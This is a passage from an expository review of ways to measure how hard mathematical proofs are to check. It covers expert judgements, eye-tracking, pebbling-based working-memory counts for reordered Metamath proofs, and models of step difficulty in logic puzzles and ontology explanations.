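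In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition by how well each explains it, and found an extremely high level of agreement. This contrasts strikingly with mathematicians' disagreements about validity, and suggests that comparisons of difficulty might work too.

Even when judges agree on how hard a proof is, their ratings may not reflect how hard it is to check. In one study, eleven judges, nearly all of them doctoral students in mathematics, compared short summaries that undergraduates had written of the uncountability proof. When the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two halves, the scores from the halves typically correlated at 0.73. The scores correlated at only 0.28 with the students' results on the multiple-choice test for the same proof. The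 judges recognised some shared quality, but it overlapped only slightly with what the test measured. Judges of difficulty could likewise agree that a proof looks hard even though readers miss few of the errors in it.

The method is also quick only for short texts. Those judges needed about 22 seconds per pair because the summaries were no longer than 40 words. A judge comparing two unfamiliar research proofs would have to read both before choosing, and asking for a verdict on each might then be more informative.

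### Ratings of effort and intricacy

Educational psychologists often ask people to rate how much mental effort a task took, commonly on a nine-point scale. The rating takes a few seconds and works with a single proof. Cai, Gorgun and Demmans Epp (2025), in *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item*, note that researchers have criticised such ratings as subjective. They instead used the difficulty of items on a learning platform, estimated from learners' answers, and the results fitted existing theories of mental load. The same method could be used wherever readers answer questions, although the study did not involve proofs. Unlike a rating, however, item difficulty can't show that a reader who got everything right found the work exhausting.

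Ratings are also useful only if "hard" means something distinct to the people who give them. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein studied the adjectives mathematicians use to describe proofs. They compiled one list of these adjectives by searching 1.83 million words of discussion on MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer one another's questions (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014). In a survey published in 2015 as *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, they asked mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of a long list of adjectives described it. They then looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together across respondents.

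Four dimensions emerged: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Words such as "dense", "difficult" and "intricate" are at one end of the intricacy dimension, and "simple" is at the other. Beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity, although mathematicians often speak as if the two went together. A mathematician who calls a proof ugly has therefore said little about how hard it is to follow, so a questionnaire should ask about intricacy directly.

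Since every respondent had a different proof in mind, the survey could not show whether two people would call the same proof intricate. Inglis and Aberdein tested this separately by asking mathematicians to rate one proof on all four dimensions, and the mathematicians disagreed widely on each, including intricacy. Some of the disagreement probably arose because people use rating scales differently, a problem that asking them to compare pairs of proofs would avoid. Differences in what the mathematicians already knew must also account for some of it. A rating of intricacy therefore depends on both the proof and the reader, and an experimenter needs many readers to learn much about the proof.

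### Signals from the body

Verdicts, test answers and ratings are collected after reading, while physiological signals show how effort changes from line to line. Pupils widen slightly when people concentrate, and heart rate and skin conductance change under strain. Researchers have also scanned programmers' brains while they read code.

Eye-tracking is the most practical of these for proofs, because it needs only cameras under a screen and links each moment of effort to a place in the text. The Loughborough undergraduates paused on formulae for an average of 433 milliseconds and the mathematicians for 343, which suggests that the same symbols took the students more work. But a long pause can mean either that a reader is stuck or that she has noticed something interesting. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that the recordings do not show why someone looked at a line or whether she understood it.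 Pupil size and heart rate are harder still to interpret, because pupil size also responds to the brightness of the page and heart rate to many things besides effort.

The signals are most convincing when an experimenter varies one demand and keeps the rest of the task the same. Inglis and Alcock describe an experiment that John Gould published in 1973, in which people memorised a list of letters and then searched a display for them. When the list was longer, their eyes rested longer on each letter in the display. The letters were no harder to read, so the extra time came from what people were holding in memory.

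## Measuring how much the reader must keep in mind

Readers of a proof must similarly remember a result, or go back and find it again, when the author establishes it on one line and does not use it until many lines later. How often this happens depends partly on the order of the steps. Most proofs allow several orders, so an author can reduce how much readers must remember without changing the proof's length. A formal proof records exactly which steps depend on which, so a program can count the results a reader must remember at each point.

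### Proof graphs and pebbles

In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) measured how much the reader must keep in mind for proofs in Metamath's library of set theory. They compare a proof to a lecture at a chalkboard, where the speaker writes each intermediate result on the board and erases it after its last use. The amount of chalk used corresponds to the length of the proof, and the size of the board limits how many results can stay up at once. Even a small board can overwhelm the audience if it stays cluttered throughout the lecture.

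To measure this, they turn each proof into a proof graph, which has one point for each step and an arrow from each step to every later step that uses it. The steps can go in any order that keeps every arrow pointing forward. They then play a pebbling game on the graph, a standard way to study how much storage a computation needs. The player goes through the steps in order and puts a pebble on each one, but only if all its premises have pebbles. A pebble comes off once the player has reached every step that uses the result, and only the conclusion keeps its pebble. So the pebbles in play mark the results that later steps will use. Peak space is the most pebbles in play at once. Cumulative cost is the number in play after each step, added up over all the steps.

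The smallest example in the paper is double modus ponens. Modus ponens is the rule that P and P → Q together give Q, where the arrow means "implies", and this proof uses it twice:

- A: ψ, a premise
- B: φ, a premise
- C: φ → (ψ → χ), a premise
- D: ψ → χ, from B and C
- E: χ, from A and D

The author can state all three premises at the start, or leave A until just before the step that needs it.

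| Step | Order A, B, C, D, E | Pebbles | Order B, C, D, A, E | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | B, C | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3 | D | 1 |
| 4 | A, D | 2 | D, A | 2 |
| 5 | E | 1 | E | 1 |
| Cumulative cost | | 9 | | 7 |

Both versions have five steps, but leaving A until later lowers the peak from 3 to 2 and the cumulative total from 9 to 7. When A comes earlier, the reader has to keep ψ in mind through three steps that don't use it.

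Metamath's files use the order with the higher peak. The program that verifies them keeps results in a stack and takes each theorem's premises from the top in a fixed sequence, and the library lists P before P → Q. If the library listed the implication first, the file would have the order C, B, D, A, E, with a peak of 2. How much readers have to remember therefore depends on a convention that means nothing to them.

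### Distance between a premise and its use

An older approach measures distances on the page. Pak (2014), in *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial*, borrowed a rule from the linguist Otto Behaghel, who held that things that belong together in thought also appear close together in a text. For proofs, this means a premise should appear close to the step that uses it.

Lindsay and colleagues compute two measures of this kind. The mean index distance is the average number of places between a premise and its use. If the graph has m arrows, and the arrow from u to v spans pos(v) − pos(u) places, then

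mean index distance = (sum of pos(v) − pos(u) over all arrows) / m.

Double modus ponens has four arrows. In the order A, B, C, D, E, the arrow from A to E spans four places, the one from B to D spans two, and the other two span one each, so the mean span is 8/4 = 2. In the order B, C, D, A, E, the total is 6 and the mean is 1.5. The adjacency rate, which is the share of arrows that span exactly one place, is 2/4 in both orders, so it does not reflect the improvement.

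Mean distance and cumulative cost are closely related. If a proof uses each result only once, the result's pebble stays on for as many steps as its arrow spans, and the cumulative cost is the total distance plus one for the conclusion (8 + 1 = 9 and 6 + 1 = 7). The two totals can differ by much more when a result has several uses. Suppose a proof establishes a bound at step 1 and uses it at steps 10, 11 and 12. The distances add up to 9 + 10 + 11 = 30, but the pebble stays on for only 11 steps. The 11 is more realistic for a reader who remembers the bound, and the 30 for one who looks it up each time.

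### Reordering 47,248 proofs

Lindsay and colleagues then wrote a program to find better orders. It does a depth-first search backwards from the conclusion. Before writing down a step, it writes down everything the step depends on, finishing the whole branch behind one premise before starting on the next. The only decision left is which branch to take first.

The program takes the heavier branch first. Suppose one branch needs up to four pebbles at once and another needs up to two. The player must keep one pebble on the first branch's result while working through the second. Starting with the heavier branch gives a peak of 4, because the lighter one then needs only 2 + 1 = 3. Starting with the lighter branch gives a peak of 4 + 1 = 5. To keep cumulative cost low, the player should usually take the longer branch first, because the first result must be kept for as many steps as the second branch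 contains.

To calculate the weights, the program uses Sethi-Ullman numbering, a method that computer scientists developed in 1970 for evaluating arithmetic expressions with little storage. A step without premises has weight 1. For any other step, the program sorts the weights of its k premises from largest to smallest, w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, and takes the largest of

w₁, w₂ + 1, w₃ + 2, …, wₖ + k − 1.

In double modus ponens, B and C have weight 1, so D has weight 2. D therefore goes before A, which has weight 1, and the program produces the order B, C, D, A, E. When two branches have equal weights, the program breaks the tie with another weight, which mostly reflects the number of steps in each branch.

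The library contains 47,248 proofs, with a median of 15 steps, a peak of 5 and a cumulative cost of 38. In 29,338 of them, no result is used more than once. For these proofs, Sethi-Ullman numbering is known to give the lowest possible peak.

| Effect of reordering | No result has more than one use (29,338 proofs) | Some results have several uses (17,910 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in peak | 12.5% | 23.6% |
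| Average fall in cumulative cost | 14.1% | 25.0% |
| Peak rose | none | 2.5% of proofs |
| Cumulative cost rose | 0.5% of proofs | 4.3% of proofs |
| Mean distance rose | 0.5% of proofs | 5.3% of proofs |
| Adjacency rate fell | none | 21.8% of proofs |

Choosing the branches at random changed the averages by about one per cent or less, which suggests that Metamath's own order is arbitrary as far as memory is concerned. The program takes about two millionths of a second per step on a laptop.

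One eight-step proof originally opens with a result that only the last step uses. Moving it and one other result to just before their uses cuts the peak from 4 to 2 and the cumulative load from 20 to 12. A larger example is prmunb, the theorem that there is always a prime above any given number. Its proof introduces a fact called nnnn0 in step 1 but does not use it until step 48. The program moves nnnn0 to step 47 and makes other changes, which together lower the peak from 9 to 6 and the cumulative load from 224 to 137. Moving nnnn0 accounts for about half of the drop in cumulative load.

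### When the measures disagree

For a proof called subcan, the program lowered the peak pebble count from 5 to 4 and the cumulative pebble count from 24 to 21. But the mean distance rose from 2.6 to 2.7, and the number of premises placed directly before their use fell from 4 to 3. The new version is easier to follow by the pebble counts but slightly harder by Behaghel's rule.

Reordering a proof can also lower its cumulative pebble count while raising its peak. The proof neifval has a branch of five steps and a branch of nine, which meet in the conclusion. The original takes the short branch first, so the reader has to remember its result for nine steps. The program takes the long branch first, so the reader has to remember its result for only five, and the cumulative count falls from 31 to 27. But the short branch needs three pebbles at its busiest point, and the reader now also has to remember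 the long branch's result while working through it, so the peak rises from 3 to 4. Lindsay and colleagues think that a brief spike may be worth accepting. That depends on whether four results at once are too many for the reader, which pebble counts don't measure.

For knoppndvlem3, the program's order is worse. It raises the peak from 3 to 4 and the cumulative cost from 20 to 21, because a depth-first search has to finish each branch before starting another, and in this proof it is better to switch between them. Such cases are easy to guard against by computing both measures for each order and keeping the old order if it is better.

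Pak had found similar conflicts in Mizar, where an author can begin a step with "then" to show that it uses the step directly before it. His example is a 17-step proof that, in a field, the inverse of a product is the product of the inverses. In a deliberately poor version, only one step uses its predecessor. He checked all 359,598 valid orders and found that at most 12 steps can do so. One order with 12 such steps also has the smallest possible total distance, 38. But it uses four labels, the names by which later steps refer back to a result, when another order needs only three, and its longest distance is 7 when 5 is possible. Every order with three labels has a total distance of at least 41, and every order with a longest distance of 5 needs at least six labels. No order is best on all four measures, so someone has to decide which matters most.

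### Finding the best order

Trying every order is possible for 17 steps but would take far too long for a few hundred. Pak proved that finding an order with the most "then" steps is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every proof, and such a method would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that people have long tried to solve quickly. One of these is the feedback arc set problem, which is to remove as few links as possible from a network of one-way links so that no loops remain. Pak shows how to turn such a network into a proof graph whose best order reveals which links to remove.

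The problem is just as hard when no step has more than two premises, and Pak shows that real Mizar proofs can have the graphs in question. Minimising the total distance or the longest distance is also NP-complete. The minimum number of labels, however, can be found quickly because of Mizar's rules about where labels must appear.

These results limit how well a program can rewrite a proof, but they do not affect measurement. A program can compute the peak, the cumulative cost or the mean distance of a given order in a single pass through the file, so anyone can quickly compare two existing versions of a proof, even very long ones.

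Lindsay and colleagues tested no human readers, so they have so far shown improvements only in pebble counts. Pak did plan to test readers. Webis' *Karol Pak*, a bibliography page, lists a 2016 workshop paper by him and Aleksy Schubert, subtitled "experimental setting", on how the order of steps affects readability. Lindsay and colleagues describe this work as involving human subjects, but they cite no result from it to support their measures. For now, the argument for counting pebbles rests mainly on what psychologists know about memory.

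### Width, chunks and relations

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed something close to peak space in 2007, after asking why some proofs are easier to remember than others. Hanna (2014) explains his idea in *The width of a proof*. Gowers borrowed the word "width" from computer science, where it refers to the storage an algorithm needs. A proof's width is roughly how many steps, or "step-generating thoughts", a person must remember at once. Multiplying 47 by 52 in the usual way means remembering one row of digits while working out the next. Someone who notices that 47 × 53 = (50 − 3)(50 + 3) = 2500 − 9 only has to subtract 47 to get 2444, and never has much to remember.

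Hanna objects that a few digits and the idea of a difference of two squares are different kinds of item, and that the idea may take up more of a person's capacity. She also suggests considering how long each item has to stay in mind. Cumulative cost does this for the steps of a proof, though it still gives every item the same weight.

Gowers's "step-generating thoughts" are harder to represent with pebbles. Hanna gives a proof that √2 is irrational which relies on the identity √2 = (2 − √2)/(√2 − 1). If p/q equals √2 and is in lowest terms, the identity turns it into (2q − p)/(p − q), which has the same value but smaller terms, a contradiction. A reader who remembers only the identity can reconstruct the rest. But Lindsay and colleagues allow the player to derive each step only once, so a result must stay in memory until its last use. The ordinary pebbling game also lets the player drop a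 result and derive it again, though this takes extra steps. Mathematicians do this when they forget a routine formula and work it out again, so the peak may overestimate how much they must keep in mind.

Nelson Cowan's widely used estimate is that people can hold about four chunks in memory. A chunk is a group of items treated as one unit, such as 007 or 911. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* contrasts this estimate with George Miller's older figure of about seven items and shows how much the number depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. None of these is much like an intermediate result in a proof. Still, the median Metamath proof has a peak of 5 pebbles, and prmunb has a peak of 6 even after reordering, so proofs do seem to reach the range where people struggle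 to remember everything they need. Lindsay and colleagues doubt that reordering makes a noticeable difference when even the best order requires the reader to keep a great deal in mind.

Psychologists also disagree about whether memory has a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains that some think people store roughly four items precisely and lose the rest, while others think any number of items share a limited resource, so each additional item makes all of them less precise. If the first view is right, the main thing to measure is how often a proof goes above four pebbles. If the second is right, there is no threshold. A reader holding six results would remember all of them but might forget whether an inequality was strict, so cumulative cost would probably be the better summary.

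To check a step, the reader has to remember its premises and see how they fit together. Graeme Halford and colleagues studied a task of this kind in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics sets of bar graphs with incomplete descriptions and asked them to complete each description to match the graphs. The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a fertiliser might help only in wet years, and in a three-way interaction that might be true on clay but not on sand. Solving these problems requires considering all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

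The nearest equivalent in a proof graph is the number of arrows leading into a single step. All the premises of a step must have pebbles at the same time, so in any order the peak is at least the largest number of premises that any step has. Mizar accepts up to 25 references in one step, a limit its developers set only to keep checking times down. By Halford's result, a reader would struggle with far fewer premises, but only if they interact. A step that adds up ten inequalities has ten premises, but a reader can add them one at a time. *Planning Following Stroke* uses Halford's term for this, segmentation, and notes that any estimate of complexity has to allow for it. Counting arrows doesn't distinguish the ten inequalities from ten conditions that depend on one another.

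Shortening a proof can make this kind of load worse. Mizar has a tool that looks for steps the checker doesn't need because a later step would still pass if it cited their premises directly. Suppose a checker could go straight from A, B and C to E in double modus ponens. Without D, the proof has four steps instead of five, but its last step has three premises, so the peak can't be lower than 3, and the cumulative cost is still 7. Pak warns that steps the machine doesn't need can be crucial for a person trying to follow the idea, and Mizar's developers let the author decide whether to delete them.

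### What pebble counts leave out

In the chalkboard comparison, the speaker knows the whole proof and decides when to erase something. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that their measures therefore describe how much an audience must remember when a good speaker decides what to keep. Someone reading a file alone doesn't know at line 1 whether line 48 will use the result, so she either tries to remember everything or guesses, and the pebble count may be too low for her. Layout can help her decide what to forget. In a Mizar proof, an unlabeled step is used only in the next step, so Pak points out that readers can forget a run of such steps once they reach its end.

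Pebble counts are also the same for every reader, although people need little effort to retain what they already know. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had learned well. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's limit applies only when long-term memory contributes very little. The reduction in prmunb therefore looks much less impressive. The fact that waits for 47 steps, nnnn0, is that every positive whole number is also non-negative. Readers of that proof need no effort to remember this, yet moving it produces about half of the fall in cumulative cost. A better count would give such facts little or no weight and treat a familiar definition or lemma as one chunk,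 however much it contains.

Readers can also look back at the page to find a premise they have forgotten. The distance to the premise may predict how long this takes better than the number of pebbles does. The eye-tracking studies at Loughborough fit this to some extent, since mathematicians constantly moved back and forth between neighbouring lines. But those arguments were only a few lines long, so the studies provide little evidence about a premise forty lines away.

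Software can take over more of the work of remembering. Lean can display the current goal and the facts available for proving it next to the proof, much like the board in the lecture. Peter Scholze discussed the difficulty of keeping track of a proof in a June 2021 post on the Xena Project blog, halfway through the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the project to formalise his proof about what he calls liquid vector spaces. He wrote that one of his main difficulties in finding the proof was that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM", and he expected readers to have the same trouble. Johan Commelin, who led the formalisation, told Scholze that he himself needed to see only one or two steps ahead because Lean kept track of the goal. This evidence is the recollection of two experts, not a measurement, and Commelin was writing a formal proof rather than checking a finished one. But it concerns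 research-level mathematics, and it suggests that a proof that overloads someone reading on paper may be manageable with the goal on a screen.

The game also assumes that people work from the premises to the conclusion. Many proofs run the other way in places, with phrases such as "it is enough to show that", and the mathematicians in Weber's study looked at an argument's structure before its details. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that black-white pebbling could represent this. A black pebble marks a result the reader has established, and a white pebble marks one she has taken on trust and must still justify. She may remove a white pebble only when all the premises of that result have pebbles. In double modus ponens, she could accept ψ → χ for the moment, see that it gives χ once she has ψ, and then go back to B and C to justify it. Until she does, she has to remember that the justification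 is missing, so the white pebble counts towards her load. With this change, the method might extend to Mizar, Isabelle and Lean. In Lean, however, one line can stand for many kernel steps, and somebody would first have to decide which of them a reader goes through.

Their other proposal is weighted pebbling, which would assign more weight to formulas with more symbols or deeper nesting. If each letter and each arrow counts as one symbol, then ψ, φ and χ have weight 1, ψ → χ has weight 3 and φ → (ψ → χ) has weight 5. The load after each step is then 1, 2, 7, 4 and 1 in the order A, B, C, D, E, and 1, 6, 3, 4 and 1 in the order B, C, D, A, E. The peak still falls, from 7 to 6, but both loads add up to 15, so the second order no longer reduces the cumulative cost. Delaying ψ means that the reader holds it for less time but holds the longer formula ψ → χ for more. Symbol counts are only a guess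 at the right weights, though, because a reader who recognises a long formula as a standard inequality may find it as easy to hold as a single letter.

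## Measuring how hard each step is

A pebble count measures how much a reader has to remember between steps, but neither it nor a count of steps measures how hard each step is to follow once its premises are in view. A short proof can lose more readers than a long one if one of its steps is hard. Suppose that following one step is independent of following the others. If 99 per cent of readers can follow each step of a forty-step proof, then 0.99^40 of them, or about 67 per cent, follow the whole proof. If a five-step proof has four steps that are just as easy and one that only half the readers can follow, then 0.99^4 × 0.5, or about 48 per cent, follow the whole proof.

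Multiplying the shares of readers who can follow each step is awkward for long proofs, so it helps to define the difficulty of a step as −ln p, where p is the share who can follow it. The difficulties of the steps can then be added. A step that 99 per cent of readers follow has difficulty 0.010, and a step that half follow has difficulty 0.693, about 69 times as much.

Real readers don't fail independently, because someone who is weak in algebra will stumble at every algebraic step. In the forty-step proof, 99 per cent of readers follow the whole proof if the same 1 per cent fail at every step, but only 60 per cent do if different readers fail at each step. For the five-step proof, the corresponding figures are 50 and 46 per cent. The five-step proof is therefore harder however the failures overlap, although the overlap could reverse the order if the figures were closer.

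The number of steps also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) point out in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that anyone can shorten a proof by merging neighbouring steps, because logic requires only that each conclusion follow from its premises. Every proof can be reduced this way to a single step from all the premises to the theorem, which is as few steps as a proof can have but among the hardest to follow.

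### Counting the small inferences inside a step

A step is often hard because the author has packed several small inferences into it and the reader has to find them. If so, the number of small inferences should predict how long people take. Strannegård, Ulfsbäcker and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic* (2010) with eight computer science students in Sweden. The students saw 80 logical formulas one at a time and had 45 seconds to decide whether each was a tautology, a formula that is true whatever its parts stand for, such as "if P and Q, then P". Half of the formulas were tautologies. For each formula, the researchers found the shortest proof of the correct answer in a system that imitates the limits of human memory. The length of that proof correlated with the average time students took to answer correctly, at 0.89 for tautologies and 0.87 for the other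 formulas.

Those correlations are very high, but the formulas were simple and the participants few. Strannegård, Engström and colleagues (2013) gave ten students a richer task in *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic*. Each of the 50 items showed a picture of three or four coloured nodes with links between them, and a sentence in logical notation. The students had to decide whether the sentence was true of the picture. One sentence meant "there is a node with no link to any blue node".

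The proof system starts with the whole sentence as a closed box and opens it a little at a time, as a reader might. A closed box counts as one symbol, however much it contains, and no line of the proof may be longer than eight symbols. A formula of the form "true or A" can therefore be proved without opening A. For the sentence about blue nodes, the proof opens the outer part, picks node 3 and checks the four nodes one by one, taking eight steps in all. Proof size, the total length of all the lines, stands for the amount of information that has to pass through working memory. A program searched for the smallest proof of each item.

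| Measure | Time, true items | Time, false items | Accuracy, true items | Accuracy, false items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| Proof length in steps | 0.49 | 0.76 | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Working memory needed | 0.53 | 0.66 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Number of quantifiers ("for all", "there is") | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Length of the sentence | 0.35 | 0.63 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
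| Number of negations | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.56 |

Proof size correlates with response time at least as well as any other measure in the table, but its lead is small. On the false items, counting the quantifiers does nearly as well. With only 24 true items, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 is wide, from about 0.18 to 0.77, and covers most of the differences in that column.

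Proof size has almost no relation to accuracy, so it is a poor predictor of errors. Only the number of negations has a sizeable relation to accuracy. One false item claimed that whenever there is no link from x to y, y is yellow. Its smallest proof has five steps, but only two of the ten students got it right, while six got the item with a 38-step proof right. Two out of ten is worse than guessing, which suggests that students misread the item in the same way rather than got lost in a long chain of reasoning. Strannegård and colleagues later learned that some participants thought x and y had to be different nodes, which the instructions had not addressed.

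They also acknowledge that proof size reflects the effort of verifying a proof once someone has found it, while their participants had to find it first. A reader who meets a gap in a published proof must also find the missing steps. The effort of finding those steps may increase with the effort of verifying them when the gap is small, but it need not when the gap is large.

### Rules that people have at hand

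Counting small inferences still treats them all as equally hard. The psychologist Lance Rips, a co-author of the 2013 study, had already developed a theory that doesn't, in his book *The Psychology of Proof*. In his theory, people reason with mental rules similar to those of natural deduction, a style of formal logic close to ordinary argument, in which one makes assumptions, splits into cases and draws conclusions from each. A person can miss a valid inference because she lacks a rule it needs or doesn't think of it. Rips therefore assigns each rule its own probability of being available, so an argument's difficulty depends on which rules it needs as well as how many. For example, almost everyone accepts the step from P and "if P, then Q" to Q, but many people hesitate over the step from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

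A rival school, founded by Philip Johnson-Laird, holds that people imagine the situations in which the premises are true and look for one in which the conclusion fails. On that view, a step is hard when people have to consider many situations. Strannegård and colleagues note that this school has mostly analysed particular examples, while Rips's theory exists as a computer program, PSYCOP. A program is easier to turn into a text measure because it can process arguments that nobody has analysed by hand.

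Children's puzzles provide much more data than experiments with eight or ten students. In Deductive Mastermind, a game in the Dutch online learning system Math Garden, the player sees several guesses at a hidden colour code, with feedback on each, and has to work out the code. Suppose the code consists of two different colours from red, blue, green and yellow. The guess "red, blue" has one colour in the right place and one that isn't in the code, and so does "green, blue". The player has to consider two cases. If red is in the right place, blue isn't in the code, so green would also have to be first, which is impossible. So blue must be second, and yellow first. If the player sees only the guess "blue, yellow", with both colours right but in the wrong places, she can just swap them. Both puzzles have the same answer, but only the first requires her to explore a possibility and abandon it.

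*An analytic tableaux model for Deductive Mastermind* (2013) predicts the difficulty of each puzzle from the size of a tree that has a branch for each case and closes a branch when it reaches a contradiction. Thoft and Gierasimczuk, in *Cognitive Complexity of Logical Reasoning in Games*, wrote programs that solve the same puzzles by natural deduction and by resolution. Resolution, a method suited to machines, breaks everything into short "or" statements and cancels opposite terms until it reaches a contradiction. They report that the natural-deduction measures agree with the tree measures and with how hard players found the puzzles. Their one-paragraph abstract includes no correlations or sample size, and no such result for resolution. If the resolution measures did match players' difficulty less well, that would mean proof length predicts human difficulty only when the steps of the proof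 system somewhat resemble human reasoning.

Besides the tree, another possible explanation is that some feedback is harder to interpret. *The Development of Deductive Reasoning in Mastermind* (Rothe, Kachergis and Raijmakers) takes data from thousands of players aged 5 to 12 and uses information theory to model how easily a child with limited capacity can interpret the feedback. Puzzles that split into cases usually also have feedback that is hard to interpret, so the two explanations will often predict that the same puzzles are hard. An experiment to separate them would need puzzles for which their predictions differ.

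### Scores for steps in ontologies

Researchers have developed step difficulty furthest for ontologies, which are collections of formal statements about a subject, such as medicine. A program called a reasoner derives their consequences, and the people who maintain an ontology sometimes need to know why it has produced an odd one. Borgwardt and colleagues used this example in an experiment:

- Every cell culture is a material object.
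- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

It follows that there are no cell cultures. A cell culture would contain an atom, which would have to be a cell and therefore a compound, but no atom is a compound. The five statements form a justification, a set of statements that implies the consequence but would not if any one of them were removed. Many tools show only the justification and leave the user to work out the argument.

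In *Toward cognitive support for OWL justifications* (2013), Matthew Horridge and colleagues devised a score for how hard it is for people to see that a consequence follows from its justification, and tested it in user studies. (OWL is the standard language for ontologies on the web.) *The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the factors in the score, including how deeply the expressions are nested, how many kinds of statement and logical construction appear, and whether the argument relies on a concept that turns out to cover everything or nothing. A program can compute the score from the text alone, even for inferences that nobody has tested on people. But the score is for going directly from a justification to a consequence, and tests of that don't show that it also works for every small step of a longer proof.

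Tu Anh Nguyen and colleagues tested people on deduction rules that occur in ontologies and recorded the share who answered correctly for each rule. To predict how many people will follow a proof, they multiply the success rates of its rules. If 95, 70 and 90 per cent of people can follow the three rules in a proof, the prediction is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60 per cent, and the 70 per cent step is the obvious place to add an explanation. Borgwardt and colleagues say the model is for proofs of a few steps, so it provides little evidence about proofs with hundreds.

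Multiplying the success rates for each step also assumes that readers' errors at different steps are independent, which is false when the same misconception affects several steps. Logically, "she has only children who are doctors" is true of someone with no children, but many people think it implies that she has a child who is a doctor. A reader who doesn't know this will go wrong at every step that relies on it. If 80 per cent of readers understand the point and a proof relies on it three times, multiplying gives an estimate that 51 per cent will follow the proof, when the true figure could be close to 80.

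### Searching for the easiest proof

With a weight for each step, a program can look for the easiest proof instead of the shortest. A group in Dresden has built such programs, starting with Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*. They first ask a reasoner for all the steps that might be useful, and then choose a proof from among them. If a step of weight w derives a statement from k premises, the statement costs

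cost = w + cost of premise 1 + … + cost of premise k.

The program starts from the given statements and repeatedly finalises the remaining statement with the lowest total weight, much as a route planner does with towns and distances. If every w is 1, it minimises the number of steps. If it also uses the largest of the premises' totals instead of their sum, it minimises depth, the length of the longest chain from a given statement to the conclusion. With w = −ln p, the program would find the proof that Nguyen's model predicts the most people can follow.

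This method is fast because it counts a result again each time the proof uses it. If a proof may derive a result once and reuse it, finding the smallest proof is NP-complete. Alrabbaa and colleagues expect that finding the proof with the lowest total of Horridge's scores is also NP-complete in that case. In practice, the repeated counting seems to matter little for ontologies. On 1,573 test problems, the fast method and an exhaustive search always chose equivalent proofs.

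The choice of weight matters more. The group compared proofs from ELK, a reasoner with a few fixed rules, with proofs that eliminate one concept after another until only those in the conclusion remain. Most of the elimination proofs were as small as ELK's or smaller, but their advantage shrank when the researchers added up Horridge's scores for the steps. Scoring each step separately also leaves out the effort of learning the rules, and the elimination proofs from one tool used 362 distinct ones. ELK's few rules probably get easier to follow as a reader sees them repeated.

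*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) compared elimination proofs with more detailed ones for 327 consequences from biomedical ontologies. The detailed proofs were on average 90 per cent larger. Their steps were easier on average, with a mean score 10 per cent lower, but the score of their hardest step was 29 per cent higher.

It also shows why an average is a poor summary of step difficulty. If an author adds 35 steps that 99 per cent of readers follow to the five-step proof above, the average difficulty falls from 0.15 to 0.03, but the share of readers who follow the whole proof falls from 48 to 34 per cent. Adding trivial steps cannot lower the total or the maximum difficulty. The 2025 comparison of three sets of rules also relies on averages. On the same 1,573 problems, ELK's proofs had simpler steps on average than those of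 a textbook system in 1,062 cases, while the textbook proofs were shallower in 1,503. Alrabbaa and colleagues concluded that no set of rules is best on every measure.

Users of these tools disagree about the trade-off too. For the 2022 paper, the group interviewed ten people who often work with this kind of logic. On one task, six found the elimination proof easier, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. On another, seven found ELK's individual steps easier. When asked whether a long proof with simple steps is easier to understand than a short one with intricate steps, some said yes, some said only up to a certain length, and some said no because a short proof gives a better overview.

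The Dresden researchers and psychologists at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also ran experiments. In the study by Borgwardt and colleagues, 16 students with some training in logic worked through four proofs, including the one about cell cultures. Each student saw one proof as a long text, one as a short text, one as a long tree of formulas and one as a short tree. The students rated the short versions as easier, both as texts and as trees. But the researchers had made the short versions by leaving out trivial steps and merging simple ones. Removing a step that nearly everyone can follow reduces reading time and makes the proof hardly any harder, so the result doesn't show that readers would welcome a short proof with a hard step.

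*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports this experiment and three larger online ones. Most people preferred short tree-shaped proofs, but the form of the proof made no difference to how well they answered questions about it. Preferences and ratings are therefore weak evidence that a change makes a proof easier to check. Differences between readers were easier to find. In a group of 101 people, scores on a short general reasoning test explained 30 per cent of the variation in how well they did on the logic tasks.

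### How much a step expands

Ordinary mathematics has no short list of rules that researchers could test one by one. A step may be an appeal to a theorem, a calculation, a picture or the word "similarly". Researchers can instead estimate a step's difficulty by how much longer it becomes when someone formalises it.

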